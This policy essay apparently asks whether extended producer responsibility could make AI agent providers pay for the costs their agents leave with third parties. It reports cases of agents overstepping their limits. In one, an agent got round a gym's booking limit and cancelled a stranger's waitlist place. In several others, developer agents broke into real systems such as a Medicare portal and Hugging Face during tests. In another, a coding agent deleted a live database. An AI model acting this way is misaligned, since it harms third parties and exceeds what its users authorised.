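# Who should pay the downstream costs created by deployed AI agents

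## AI agents, the costs they leave to others, and extended producer responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Agents act on websites, accounts and institutions whose owners often never agreed to deal with them and frequently bear the cost when something goes wrong. Extended producer responsibility (EPR) makes producers pay for, and sometimes organise, the handling of their products after sale. Governments apply it to packaging, electronics and other goods that end up as waste. EPR might also help settle who pays for what agents do after release, alongside ordinary liability law.

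In April 2026, a Melbourne man asked his AI agent to book gym classes, which tended to fill up. The agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for a full class, and the agent cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, which moved him up to third. He told it to put the stranger back, but it couldn't. The Next Web reported in *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* that the booking software checked whether a caller had authority to make a reservation or join a list, but not whether they had authority to cancel. The agent could therefore remove other people but not restore them. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them.

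Most of this rests on the man's own account, which ABC News, part of Australia's public broadcaster, published in August. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* describes considerable public scepticism because he sells AI products to businesses. He has since deleted his blog post about the episode and declined to speak to the BBC, according to a BBC report that SigmaLive republished as *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says the stranger lost a place in the class itself, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, and most news reports say it was a place on the waiting list. The accounts also disagree on a point that would matter a good deal in court, which is whether the cancellation came before the man asked about moving up, as The Next Web reports, or after,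 as Information Age and the BBC report.

If the account is accurate, the stranger bears the loss simply because it fell on them, and the firm behind the booking software has a flaw to repair. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to the case by advising organisations that run online services to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses at speed and scale, and to scan their software and authenticate their users accordingly. The advice is sensible, but it leaves much of the expense of living with agents to organisations that neither sold the agent nor asked for it. One place on a gym waiting list is worth very little, but the costs could grow with the number of agents, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts the number that could soon be acting for people in the billions.

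### The parties behind an agent

The term "AI agent" has no generally accepted definition. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community, who concentrated on the features that matter for liability. An agent runs with little or no human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. It breaks a goal into steps and changes course when a step fails. It can also change things in other systems, unlike a chatbot, whose output a person must act on or ignore. An agent usually consists of a large language model that plans the steps, connected to ordinary software tools that carry them out.

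The model and the tools often come from different places, so several parties stand behind any one action. The developer trains the underlying model. The system provider builds a model into an agent product, and may be the same firm as the developer. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes, such as a shop with an automated customer service desk. The user is the person who gives the agent a task. A third party is anyone affected by the agent who has no contract with those who made or ran it. (IMDA's list also separates out the firms that supply tools and building platforms.)

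In the gym case the developer was apparently Anthropic, whose model Claude did the planning. The system provider was OpenClaw, an open-source project that works with whichever model its user connects to it. There was no deployer, because the man ran the software himself. The stranger is plainly a third party. The gym is less clearly one, since the man was presumably its customer and its booking terms may bind him. Contracts can divide risk among the firms and people who sign them, but ordinarily only those parties can enforce them, as IMDA points out, so the stranger would get little help from any agreement the man had with Anthropic, OpenClaw or the gym.

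Commentators blamed different parties. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that any comparable software could have produced the same result, and that the latest models from the leading laboratories usually refuse to behave this way. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access without strong guardrails, but thought the gym's fragile software was the greater risk. The security researcher Florian Roth held the user responsible for requesting something that no legitimate feature could provide. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer cited by The Next Web, said legal liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or even the operator of the vulnerable system.

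The agent is not on Delaney's list because software is not a legal person. A teacher of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that courts redress harms committed by people or corporations answerable to them. A person or company therefore has to pay for any harm an agent causes, and if nobody is legally liable, the victim bears the cost.

### Externalities and the polluter-pays principle

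Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on others and the price does not reflect it. Downstream costs, which a deployed agent's actions leave with third parties, are externalities. Suppose a task is worth €3 to the user, costs €1 to run, and leaves the website on which the agent acts with €5 of checking and repair work. The user and the provider gain €2 between them, so the task goes ahead, although the user, provider and website together are €3 worse off.

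A corrective tax is a charge equal to the outside cost, here €5. At that rate the task is no longer worth running, so nobody runs it. If the provider adds a safeguard that costs 50 cents per task and cuts the outside cost to 20 cents, and the tax falls to 20 cents too, the task is worth running again, with €1.30 left over after all costs. The tax thus rewards a better design as well as discouraging a harmful one. The revenue goes to the treasury, so the website gets no compensation unless the government decides otherwise.

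The polluter-pays principle turns this reasoning into a rule about who pays. The OECD's *Guiding Principles Concerning the International Economic Aspects of Environmental Policies* (1972) contains the first international formulation of the principle. On the narrow reading, polluters pay for the prevention and control measures that public authorities require. A later OECD paper also describes a broad reading, under which polluters bear the full environmental cost, including damage that remains after those measures. Applied to AI agents, the narrow reading would make providers pay for the safeguards a regulator orders, and the broad reading would also make them pay for losses those safeguards fail to prevent.

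Both versions depend on knowing who the polluter is. That is easy with a factory pipe, but the polluter behind a shampoo bottle in a ditch could be the person who dropped it, the shop that sold it, the company that filled it or the firm that moulded the plastic. It is similarly hard to identify the polluter when an AI agent cancels a stranger's reservation.

### Where extended producer responsibility came from

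Thomas Lindhqvist, an environmental researcher at Lund University in Sweden, introduced extended producer responsibility (EPR) in a 1990 report to the Swedish Ministry of the Environment, written with Karl Lidgren, as several European countries were preparing policies for discarded goods. The idea was to give producers responsibilities that had traditionally rested with consumers and waste authorities. In his doctoral thesis, *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production*, Lindhqvist (2000) argues that buyers tend to overlook disposal costs that are not included in the price, and could do little about them anyway. The manufacturer may overlook them too, although it decides what the product consists of. Having to pay these costs gives the manufacturer a reason to change the design.

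In a follow-up report of April 1992, Lindhqvist defined the manufacturer as "responsible for the entire life-cycle of the product", and especially for taking it back, recycling it and disposing of it. Hot or Cool Institute's *Extended Producer Responsibility* explains that a producer's legal duties used to run for a limited time and usually went no further than guaranteeing that the product worked, regardless of the effects it had in doing so. The word "extended" refers to everything beyond that guarantee. An AI provider whose only duty is to make the agent work for its user has the same limited responsibility that producers usually had before it was extended.

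European Union law uses a narrower definition. Under the Waste Framework Directive, as amended in 2018, an EPR scheme makes producers bear financial responsibility, or both financial and organisational responsibility, for managing a product's waste stage. Usage elsewhere varies. The OECD's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024) applies the term to a product's whole life cycle, including after the consumer has finished with it. The University of New South Wales's *Extended Producer Responsibility* (2024), a commentary on the plastics treaty negotiations, reserves the term for whole-life responsibility and calls the version centred on waste simply "producer responsibility".

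Whether extended producer responsibility applies to AI agents depends on which definition is used. An agent has virtually no waste stage, and its downstream costs arise while people are using it. There would therefore be nothing to charge for under the EU definition, but there could be a great deal under Lindhqvist's. However, most of the practical systems a government might copy, such as registers, fees and collection contracts, were developed for waste.

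### One package through a scheme

A plastic shampoo bottle is a simple example of how that system works. Details differ from country to country, but the process typically goes something like this.

A company that sells shampoo under its own brand, or imports it, puts the bottle on the national market, so the law counts it as the producer even if another firm made the plastic. It must register and report how much packaging it sells, by material and weight. A seller that skips this step and pays nothing is a free rider, and the other sellers cover its share.

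The company then pays a fee to a producer responsibility organisation (PRO), a body that meets producers' obligations collectively. At an invented rate of 40 cents per kilogram, a million 30-gram bottles weigh 30 tonnes and cost the company €12,000, or 1.2 cents a bottle. Many schemes use fee modulation, which means that the rate varies with the design, so the company pays less for a bottle that is easy to recycle.

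Months later a household empties the bottle and puts it in a bin. The PRO pays a municipality or a contractor to collect it, a plant sorts it from other materials, and a recycler turns it into plastic pellets if the quality allows. The PRO reports the tonnages to the authorities. Nobody needs to know which company's bottle it was, because the company paid into a common pool before the bottle became waste, and the pool pays for bottles in general, including some whose producers have since gone out of business.

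An EPR fee therefore differs from the corrective tax described above, though both add an outside cost to the price. The fee is based on the cost of collection and recycling, and may be well below the full damage the product does. The proceeds pay for those services instead of going into the general budget. Lindhqvist counted this among the reasons governments liked the idea, since they could improve waste management without raising taxes or municipal charges.

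### A fee paid beforehand and liability paid afterwards

Producers pay a fee collectively and in advance for expected costs, whereas a single party pays liability after someone has traced a harm to it. Most disputes over who should pay for agents become clearer once the parties settle whether they are discussing a fee or liability.

Lindhqvist's 1992 model treated liability and economic responsibility as separate forms of producer responsibility. Liability is responsibility for proven environmental damage. Economic responsibility means that the producer covers all or part of the cost of collection, recycling or disposal, either directly or through a special fee. A producer can bear both at once. For example, a shampoo company that has paid its packaging fee remains liable if the bottle leaks something poisonous.

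In the gym case, the stranger could recover through liability only after discovering that an agent was involved and who was running it. The stranger would then need a legal argument, which under a negligence rule includes whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. Delaney thought the outcome would depend on what the user had authorised, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. The conflict between the news reports matters here, because the man has a much better defence if the agent cancelled the reservation before he asked to move up than if it acted on his request. Settling that point would cost far more than the place on the list was worth, so in practice the stranger would not sue.

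A fee would avoid the argument because it would not depend on who asked for what, or when. System providers could, for example, pay into a fund based on how many agents they had in service or how many tasks those agents carried out. The fund would then contribute to what booking sites spend on routinely checking for agents and correcting what they do. But the fund's managers would have no particular reason to find out which agent had misbehaved, and a careful provider would pay the same as a careless one unless the fee varied with the agent's design. The stranger would also get nothing unless the rules allowed payments to individuals.

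Lindhqvist considered some form of advance payment necessary in most cases, because producers that have gone bankrupt, or never contributed, cannot pay when the costs come due. The same worry applies to small firms selling agents. He recognised that nobody knew the future cost of recycling a complex, long-lived product such as a car, and favoured collecting the money early and compensating producers later if they had paid too much. Agents have a much shorter record than cars, so the first fees for agents would probably be less accurate.

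No government appears to have enacted EPR for AI agents as of December 2026, and there seems to be no worked-out proposal under that name. Agents are new to the law generally. *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the international law firm Baker McKenzie, finds few US laws or judicial decisions that explicitly mention them. The closest proposal is in *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The "stick" is liability, the "carrot" is immunity from liability for companies that accept measures such as outside audits, and the "net" is no-fault compensation, which pays victims of agents quickly. Like EPR, no-fault compensation doesn't require establishing who was to blame in each case. But it starts from the victim's claim, while EPR starts from the producer's obligation to pay. A producer fee could still finance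 such a scheme.

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) policies were not designed for AI agents, and they fit imperfectly, starting with how to measure the costs. A municipality can weigh bottles and knows roughly what it costs to empty a bin, but nobody has a comparable figure for a reservation cancelled by an agent, or for the afternoon a software firm spends finding out how it happened.

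## Listing and measuring the costs

Before a government charges anyone for the costs that AI agents create, it needs a list of those costs and a rough estimate of their size. Each entry should describe one kind of loss to one kind of third party, such as the staff time booking sites spend restoring reservations agents have cancelled. An entry like "harm from AI agents" is too broad, because it combines losses that fall on different people and may need different remedies.

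For each entry, the list should answer five questions:

1. Who bears the cost? It may not be the organisation the agent dealt with. If an agent cancels a stranger's hotel booking and the hotel resells the room at a discount, the hotel loses the discount, but the guest who arrives to find no room probably loses more.
2. Did that party agree to bear it? A website that sells access to agents has agreed at a price, and the cost comes off the list as far as the price covers it. A public website has invited visitors, though probably not ten thousand of them a minute.
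3. Can anyone trace the cost to an operator, meaning the deployer or user who set the agent to work? Without an operator to name, the party that bears the cost has little chance of recovering it through liability.
4. Does the cost recur predictably? A site that receives a similar number of agent visits every month can budget for next year. Nobody can budget for a break-in that way.
5. What does it come to in money? Bills are the best evidence, followed by staff hours multiplied by a wage. If nobody knows, the entry should stay blank, since a zero would suggest that somebody had looked and found nothing.

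Here are short answers for four groups of costs that agents and related software already cause.

| Cost | Who bears it | Did they agree? | Traceable to an operator? | Predictable? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server load from agents and AI crawlers | Website owners | To ordinary visits; some sell access | Only if the software identifies itself honestly | Fairly | Bandwidth and engineering bills, mostly private |
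| Checking automated submissions | Maintainers, editors, courts, public offices | To submissions, but not to this volume | The sender, usually; the software, rarely | Fairly, at large institutions | Mainly staff and volunteer time |
| Intrusions and their clean-up | The system's owner, and sometimes its users | No | Often only if the developer comes forward | No | Potentially very large, seldom published |
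| Wrong orders, payments and deletions | Businesses and strangers on the other side | To the dealings, but not to the mistakes | Often, through an account | Perhaps, in large numbers | Usually small per case; no known total |

### Server load

The bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from Wikipedia and its sister projects has risen by 50% since January 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs them, attributes the rise mainly to AI crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, according to The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025). The foundation adds in slides that the crawlers target any address on its systems, including its bug tracker and code review site.

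Crawlers also cost more per visit than people do. *Mining the commons*, an essay on AI companies' use of Wikipedia, attributes 65% of resource-intensive traffic to them, while the Wikimedia Foundation's engineers estimated in April 2025 that bots made only about 35% of page views. People mostly read popular pages, which the foundation can serve cheaply from stored copies. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which the central servers have to fetch afresh. A charge per visit would therefore understate what a crawler costs.

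Smaller hosts have the same trouble and fewer engineers to deal with it. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members run online research archives, many at university libraries, surveyed 66 repositories for *The Impact of AI Bots and Crawlers on Open Repositories* (2025). Over 90% reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week, and many had suffered slowdowns or outages. Few hosts publish what crawlers cost them, but Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that a single crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, at a cost of over $5,000, or about $68 a terabyte. It said it was discussing reimbursement with the company responsible, which was possible only because it knew which company that was.

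Wikimedia also recovers some of its costs through paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. *Mining the commons* accepts that these deals are cost recovery on a narrow reading, but raises the concern that they come close to fencing off a shared resource. Whatever those companies pay towards the load they create should be deducted from the inventory. The terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much that is.

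Most of this load probably comes from crawlers rather than agents. A crawler copies pages for a training set or a search index, whereas an agent visits a page to do something a user has asked for. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found that visits prompted by users' requests to AI products grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, but crawling for training remained far larger. Crawlers and agents therefore need separate entries. If agent providers had to pay for Wikimedia's whole 50% increase, they would mostly be paying for crawling by others.

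### The work of checking automated submissions

The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before journals have reviewed them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

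The moderators bear much of the cost, but the cap moves some of it to authors. A researcher with three good papers must now hold one back for a month. Such delays are easy to leave out of a list of costs because they don't appear on an invoice or a timesheet. A public office may not be able to set a cap. If the law requires it to consider every application or objection, its staff must read them all, however many a machine can write.

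Courts have a related problem with filings that contain material fabricated by AI, such as invented case law. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. In each case, a judge or an opposing lawyer had probably spent time looking for something that did not exist. Judges can order whoever filed the document to pay the other side's costs, so some victims are compensated. Journals and schools have no such power. Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes for TeachPrivacy, describes journals as "drowning" in AI-generated submissions and schools as losing a ridiculous number of hours to students' misuse of AI. He gives no figures, and schools' trouble with essays has more to do with chatbots than with agents.

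There are better numbers for open-source software. The volunteers and staff who maintain a program read reports from strangers about possible security flaws, and a false report can take as long to check as a real one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project was receiving about two security reports a week and that around 20% were worthless AI-generated text. Each report took three or four people perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours.

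Those figures allow a rough estimate. Two reports a week make 104 a year, and 20% of those is about 21. If three people spend half an hour on each, the project loses about 32 hours a year. If four people spend three hours on each, it loses 252. At an assumed €60 an hour, the cost is between €1,900 and €15,100 a year. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since Stenberg describes the three-hour cases as occasional.

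That is a small sum for software that so many companies use, but very few people bear it. Stenberg notes that some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report can take all the time a volunteer has that week. The estimate also leaves out the loss of rewards for genuine reports, which the project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to discourage worthless ones. Some of the 21 reports may have come from people who pasted a chatbot's answer into a form, not from agents.

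### Intrusions and their clean-up

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the incident "relatively minor", though he and the prime minister both considered it unacceptable (Information Age, *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026).

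Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, handled the clean-up. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone dealt with the message. Staff began checking the claim the following Monday, analysts continued overnight, and on Tuesday they confirmed the weakness with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them. The agency was also repairing and strengthening its systems, and the government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Information Age drew this timeline from almost 100 pages of official correspondence. The government does not appear to have published a total cost or announced any compensation from OpenAI.

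Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents gained access to data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. According to a company statement in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), OpenAI notifies organisations even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, "so the organization can investigate and take appropriate action". An early warning helps, but the organisation that receives it then has to pay for the investigation.

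The largest published cost is the more than US$500,000 a day that OpenAI says it is spending to search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents. The inventory leaves this sum out because OpenAI pays it, not a third party. According to Information Age, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that organisations there should invest more in protecting their websites. If they do, the inventory should include at least the part of that spending that agents make necessary.

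Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had a much bigger job in July, after OpenAI's agents entered its systems while taking a cybersecurity test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents they were, describes closing the weakness, rebuilding affected machines, replacing credentials and hiring outside forensic specialists, with staff working around the clock. Hugging Face used AI to analyze the more than 17,000 recorded events the agents had left, which took hours instead of days. It first had to switch to a model on its own servers, because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the analysis.

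A later review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that Hugging Face had rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* explains that the agents had scattered harmless test files around the network that looked very much like real attack software, and responders who couldn't tell the difference rebuilt the affected machines. An inventory should count that work in full, because Hugging Face had no safe way of knowing at the time that the files were harmless.

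Some of the cost fell on Hugging Face's users. The company advised them to replace their access tokens, which work much like passwords, and to review recent activity on their accounts. If 100,000 users spent five minutes each on this, they lost more than 8,000 hours in total, and nobody will bill for that time.

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Four days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, spoke of "good conversations" with the company, according to *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026). No payment seems to have been announced since. The $100 million is a poor guide to the damage, because Delangue wanted the computing power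 to help Hugging Face's community build better defences. The clean-up cost could be far lower. Axios reports that more than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so better figures may eventually come out.

During the same episode, the agents also entered the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A swarm of OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

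Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). There seem to be no public figures for what the clean-up cost the affected companies or for any compensation they received.

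All the intrusions whose circumstances are clear happened during research or testing. The developer was running its own agent, so it was also the deployer, and once it had searched its records there was little doubt about who was responsible. But a producer responsibility scheme normally charges companies for products they put on the market, and nobody had bought these agents. A fee based on sales would not have applied to the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

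### Wrong orders, payments and deletions

Mistaken transactions are the most ordinary cost on the list and have the weakest figures. One example is the cancelled place on the gym waiting list. An agent might also book tables at five restaurants, intending to keep only one, or place a bulk order that the shop then has to collect, inspect and restock. Each time, someone loses a few euros or an hour's work. Nobody appears to publish a count of these mistakes for 2025 or 2026, and many businesses probably record them as ordinary returns and cancellations.

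Some of the best-known mistakes by AI agents don't count as downstream costs. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin was the user, so he had a contract with Replit, and its chief executive apologised and offered him a refund. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, who would have been third parties if the deletion had harmed them, but Lemkin recovered the data. The stranger on the waiting list lost much less but had nobody to ask for a refund.

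The downstream cost of a mistaken payment is easy to overstate. Suppose an agent sends €200 to the wrong company. The user has lost €200 and the company has gained it, so together they are no worse off until someone spends time correcting the mistake. If the company's accounts department spends an hour tracing and returning the money, that hour is the downstream cost. Counting the €200 as well would exaggerate the harm to third parties, because the company never lost that money.

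### Why the totals are uncertain

Part of the difficulty is telling agents apart from other software and from people. A website's records usually include the name a visiting program gives, but that name can be false, and an agent that controls an ordinary browser may look much like the person it works for. Agents are even harder to identify from written submissions. Unless agents carry reliable identification, the practical approach is to examine a random sample closely and apply the result to the whole. If investigators can show that 30 of 200 sampled submissions came from agents, the best estimate for all submissions is 15%, give or take about five percentage points. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points to a similar problem with electricity, where utilities can measure how much a data centre uses but can't easily tell how much of that is for AI.

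Every estimate also needs a baseline, meaning what would have happened without agents. Wikimedia's media traffic rose from 100 units in January 2024 to 150, so the increase is a third of the new total. If traffic would have grown by 10% anyway, AI crawlers added at most 40 units, or 27% of the new total. The weakness in the Medicare portal existed before the intrusion, and Services Australia would have had to repair it eventually. Most of the repair is therefore arguably not a cost of the intrusion, although the agency had to do it in a hurry. The intrusion did cause the costs of the investigation, the overnight work and the taskforce.

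Costs are easiest to count twice when one business passes them on to another. If a booking software firm spends €10,000 on defences against agents and then raises the subscriptions it charges gyms by the same total, the gyms have borne the cost. An inventory that listed both the firm's spending and the gyms' higher subscriptions would total €20,000. A loss is also counted twice when an insurer reimburses a company and both report it. An inventory can avoid this by recording each cost once, under whoever finally bore it, and noting who paid first, since that party may hold the invoices.

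Agents also benefit some of the people they burden. A shop that spends money on handling agents may gain customers through them. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools, and the project made about 50 fixes as a result. The Medicare intrusion revealed a weakness that a criminal might have found first. It seems fair to subtract a benefit from the costs when the party bearing them also receives the benefit and would have been willing to pay for it. A shop's extra sales can offset its own costs, but not Wikimedia's. The Medicare case is more doubtful, because OpenAI could have offered to test the portal and let the agency decide.

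Intrusions are counted only when somebody finds and reports them. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, and the company has argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. OpenAI's list of affected organisations is long partly because it has searched hard. A developer that has searched less may look safer than it is, and any fee based on self-reported incidents would give developers a reason not to search.

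### Costs that belong elsewhere

Faivre and Cen discuss several larger externalities, including the water and electricity that data centres use, the jobs that AI replaces and its effects on creative work. An Ohio electricity company, for example, told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. These externalities don't belong in an inventory of downstream costs, because they don't arise from what a deployed agent does to a third party, though they may be good reasons for taxes or other laws.

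The household in Ohio would pay the same if the data centre only generated pictures and no agent ever visited a website. Job losses come from an employer's decision to use an agent that works as intended, and the agent may never deal with the person it replaces. Training on copyrighted work happens before an agent is deployed, and an author could object just as strongly if the finished model only answered questions. The crawler that collected the author's work may still have used some of a library's bandwidth, and that cost stays on the list under crawlers whether or not the work was under copyright.

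## What producer responsibility has achieved for packaging and electronics

European governments began making producers pay for packaging waste in the 1990s, and by 2016 about 400 extended producer responsibility (EPR) schemes were operating worldwide, according to the OECD's *Updated Guidance for Efficient Waste Management* (2016). Their results can inform the design of a similar scheme for AI agents. EPR schemes have succeeded in raising money for dealing with waste, and probably in collecting and recycling more of it. They have achieved much less on their other two main aims, which are to reduce waste and to make manufacturers improve their designs.

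### Raising money

The OECD guidance describes EPR as a reliable source of funding for collection and recycling. According to the OECD's summary of that guidance, EPR has also moved part of the cost from municipalities and taxpayers to producers in France and some other countries.

The Dutch scheme for scrapped cars shows what a steady income can pay for. Tijm, Dimitropoulos and in 't Veld (2021) examined it in case studies for two Dutch government research institutes, the CPB and the PBL. Car buyers paid a recycling fee, which fell from €45 to €30 between 2017 and 2021 and raised about €16 million to €17 million in a normal year. The producer responsibility organisation (PRO) used some of the money to build a plant that sorts what remains of a car after shredding. The plant was a poor investment for many years, so a private company would probably not have built it, but it came to handle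 about 15% of each car's weight.

Municipalities tend to think that producers don't pay enough. *Designing EPR to foster the EU's competitiveness and strategic autonomy* (2025), a study from Zero Waste Europe, which campaigns for less waste, collects complaints from several countries. Amorce, which represents French local authorities, put their net costs for packaging at €1.6 billion and said that Citeo, the PRO for household packaging, had paid them about €644 million in 2021, or 40%. Citeo said it had paid €847 million and that it financed 73% of the "gross reference costs". But €847 million is only 53% of Amorce's total, so much of the dispute must be about which costs to count.

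Part of the shortfall comes from how governments have written the rules. Most schemes require producers to pay only for waste that people sort into the right container. In metropolitan Barcelona, 61% of the lightweight packaging recovered in 2023 came out of mixed rubbish, and taxpayers covered most of the cost of collecting and handling it. This rule also gives a PRO a reason to collect no more than it has to, since every additional tonne adds to its bill. The CPB and PBL recommend also charging producers for products that are not collected separately.

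Nobody seems to know whether EPR has made waste management cheaper overall. In a wider review of the literature, Dimitropoulos, Tijm and in 't Veld (2021) found the effect on costs unclear, partly because PROs treat their accounts as commercially sensitive. Even a fall in a PRO's costs can be hard to interpret, because the PRO may have left more of them with somebody else. The Dutch car scheme's processing costs fell from €74 to €51 a tonne between 2015 and 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Some of the fall came from greater efficiency, but the PRO had also halved what it paid dismantling firms, from €20 a car in 2017 to €10 in 2019. The firms may have lost little by this, since the new plant had taken over part of their work.

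### Collecting and recycling more

The EU recycled 64.1% of its packaging waste in 2023, with national rates ranging from 37.3% in Romania to 79.7% in Belgium. Every member state has some form of extended producer responsibility for packaging, so having a scheme can't by itself explain the difference.

*EPR system performance in the European Union* (2026), by CIRCPACK, a unit of the waste company Veolia, compares all 27 national systems. Countries where the fee varies finely with a package's material, format and recyclability recycled 16.5 percentage points more of their packaging than countries with flat or basic fees. For rigid plastics, such as bottles and tubs, the average recycling rates were 52% and 31%, respectively.

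The number of PROs seemed to matter less. Countries with a single PRO recycled 71.8% on average, compared with 62.2% for those with competing PROs. State-run systems averaged 47.4%, but only Hungary and Croatia have them. Germany and Spain have competing PROs and recycled about 70%, close to the single-PRO average. CIRCPACK concluded that good regulation matters more than the choice of model.

EUROPEN, a packaging industry association, commissioned the study, and Veolia runs collection, sorting and recycling plants in several of the countries. The overall recycling rates come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, so there is no particular reason to distrust them. The interpretation is shakier, because CIRCPACK calls fee structure the strongest "driver" of recycling but has only shown that the two go together. The countries that recycle more than 70% of their packaging also have collection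 systems built up over decades. Cause and effect could even run the other way, because a country that already sorts its waste carefully has the data it needs to set detailed fees.

Results also vary widely between products. Zero Waste Europe reports that about 95% of tyres are collected. The rate for portable batteries was only 45% to 48% in 2020, up from about 25% in 2012.

The battery figure is less bad than it looks. The EU divides the weight of batteries collected in a year by average annual sales over that year and the previous two. If batteries last five years and sales double in that time, a country that collected every dead battery would score only a little over 50%, because those batteries were sold when the market was half the size. On the official measure, the Netherlands collected 46% in 2018. The CPB and PBL case studies give an alternative estimate of 87% of the batteries available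 for collection, excluding batteries that people exported or threw away inside an appliance.

Collecting more also appears to become expensive quite quickly. The case studies give these figures for 2016:

| Country | Portable batteries collected, as a share of recent sales | Producer fees per tonne collected |
|---|---|---|
| France | 46.4% | €1,140 |
| Netherlands | 49.0% | €2,182 |
| Switzerland | 67.8% | €5,075 |
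| Belgium | 70.7% | €5,605 |

Belgium collected 48 grams more per person than the Netherlands, and its producers paid €1.06 more per person. That comes to about €22 for each extra kilogram, ten times the Dutch average. The comparison is crude because the two countries differ in other ways and Belgium spent over a fifth of its fees on publicity. Still, it suggests that a high collection target could cost far more than a government would expect from the current average.

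There is little evidence on how well producer responsibility has worked for other electronics. Kaffine and O'Reilly (2015), in *What Have We Learned About Extended Producer Responsibility in the Past Decade?*, surveyed 395 programmes for the OECD and found that small consumer electronics were the most common product covered. They also reviewed the economic research, most of which was theoretical. Economists generally agreed that obliging producers to take products back increases recycling, and Kaffine and O'Reilly cite an evaluation of Japan's electronics recycling law by Tasaki and colleagues (2007) as an example. But they thought the field still needed studies that separated the effect of producer responsibility from that of other changes at the time.

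Electronics schemes also have trouble with long-lasting products. Solar panels in the Netherlands come under the same scheme as all other electrical equipment, and PBL's *Extended producer responsibility for energy transition technologies* (2024) finds that the scheme suits neither the panels' long lives nor their materials. A panel can stay on a roof for decades, and its producer may have closed by the time anyone takes it down.

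### Reducing waste

Packaging waste per person in the EU has grown by 20% in twenty years, according to Zero Waste Europe, and plastic packaging waste grew by 27% in ten. The growth in packaging waste has cancelled out roughly seven percentage points of recycling. Packaging waste came to 177.8 kg per person in 2023, of which about 64% was recycled and about 64 kg was not. Growth of 20% implies a total of about 148 kg twenty years earlier, when a recycling rate of 57% would have left the same 64 kg.

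Similarly, sales of electrical goods have more than doubled, and people now replace a larger share of appliances within five years because of a defect.

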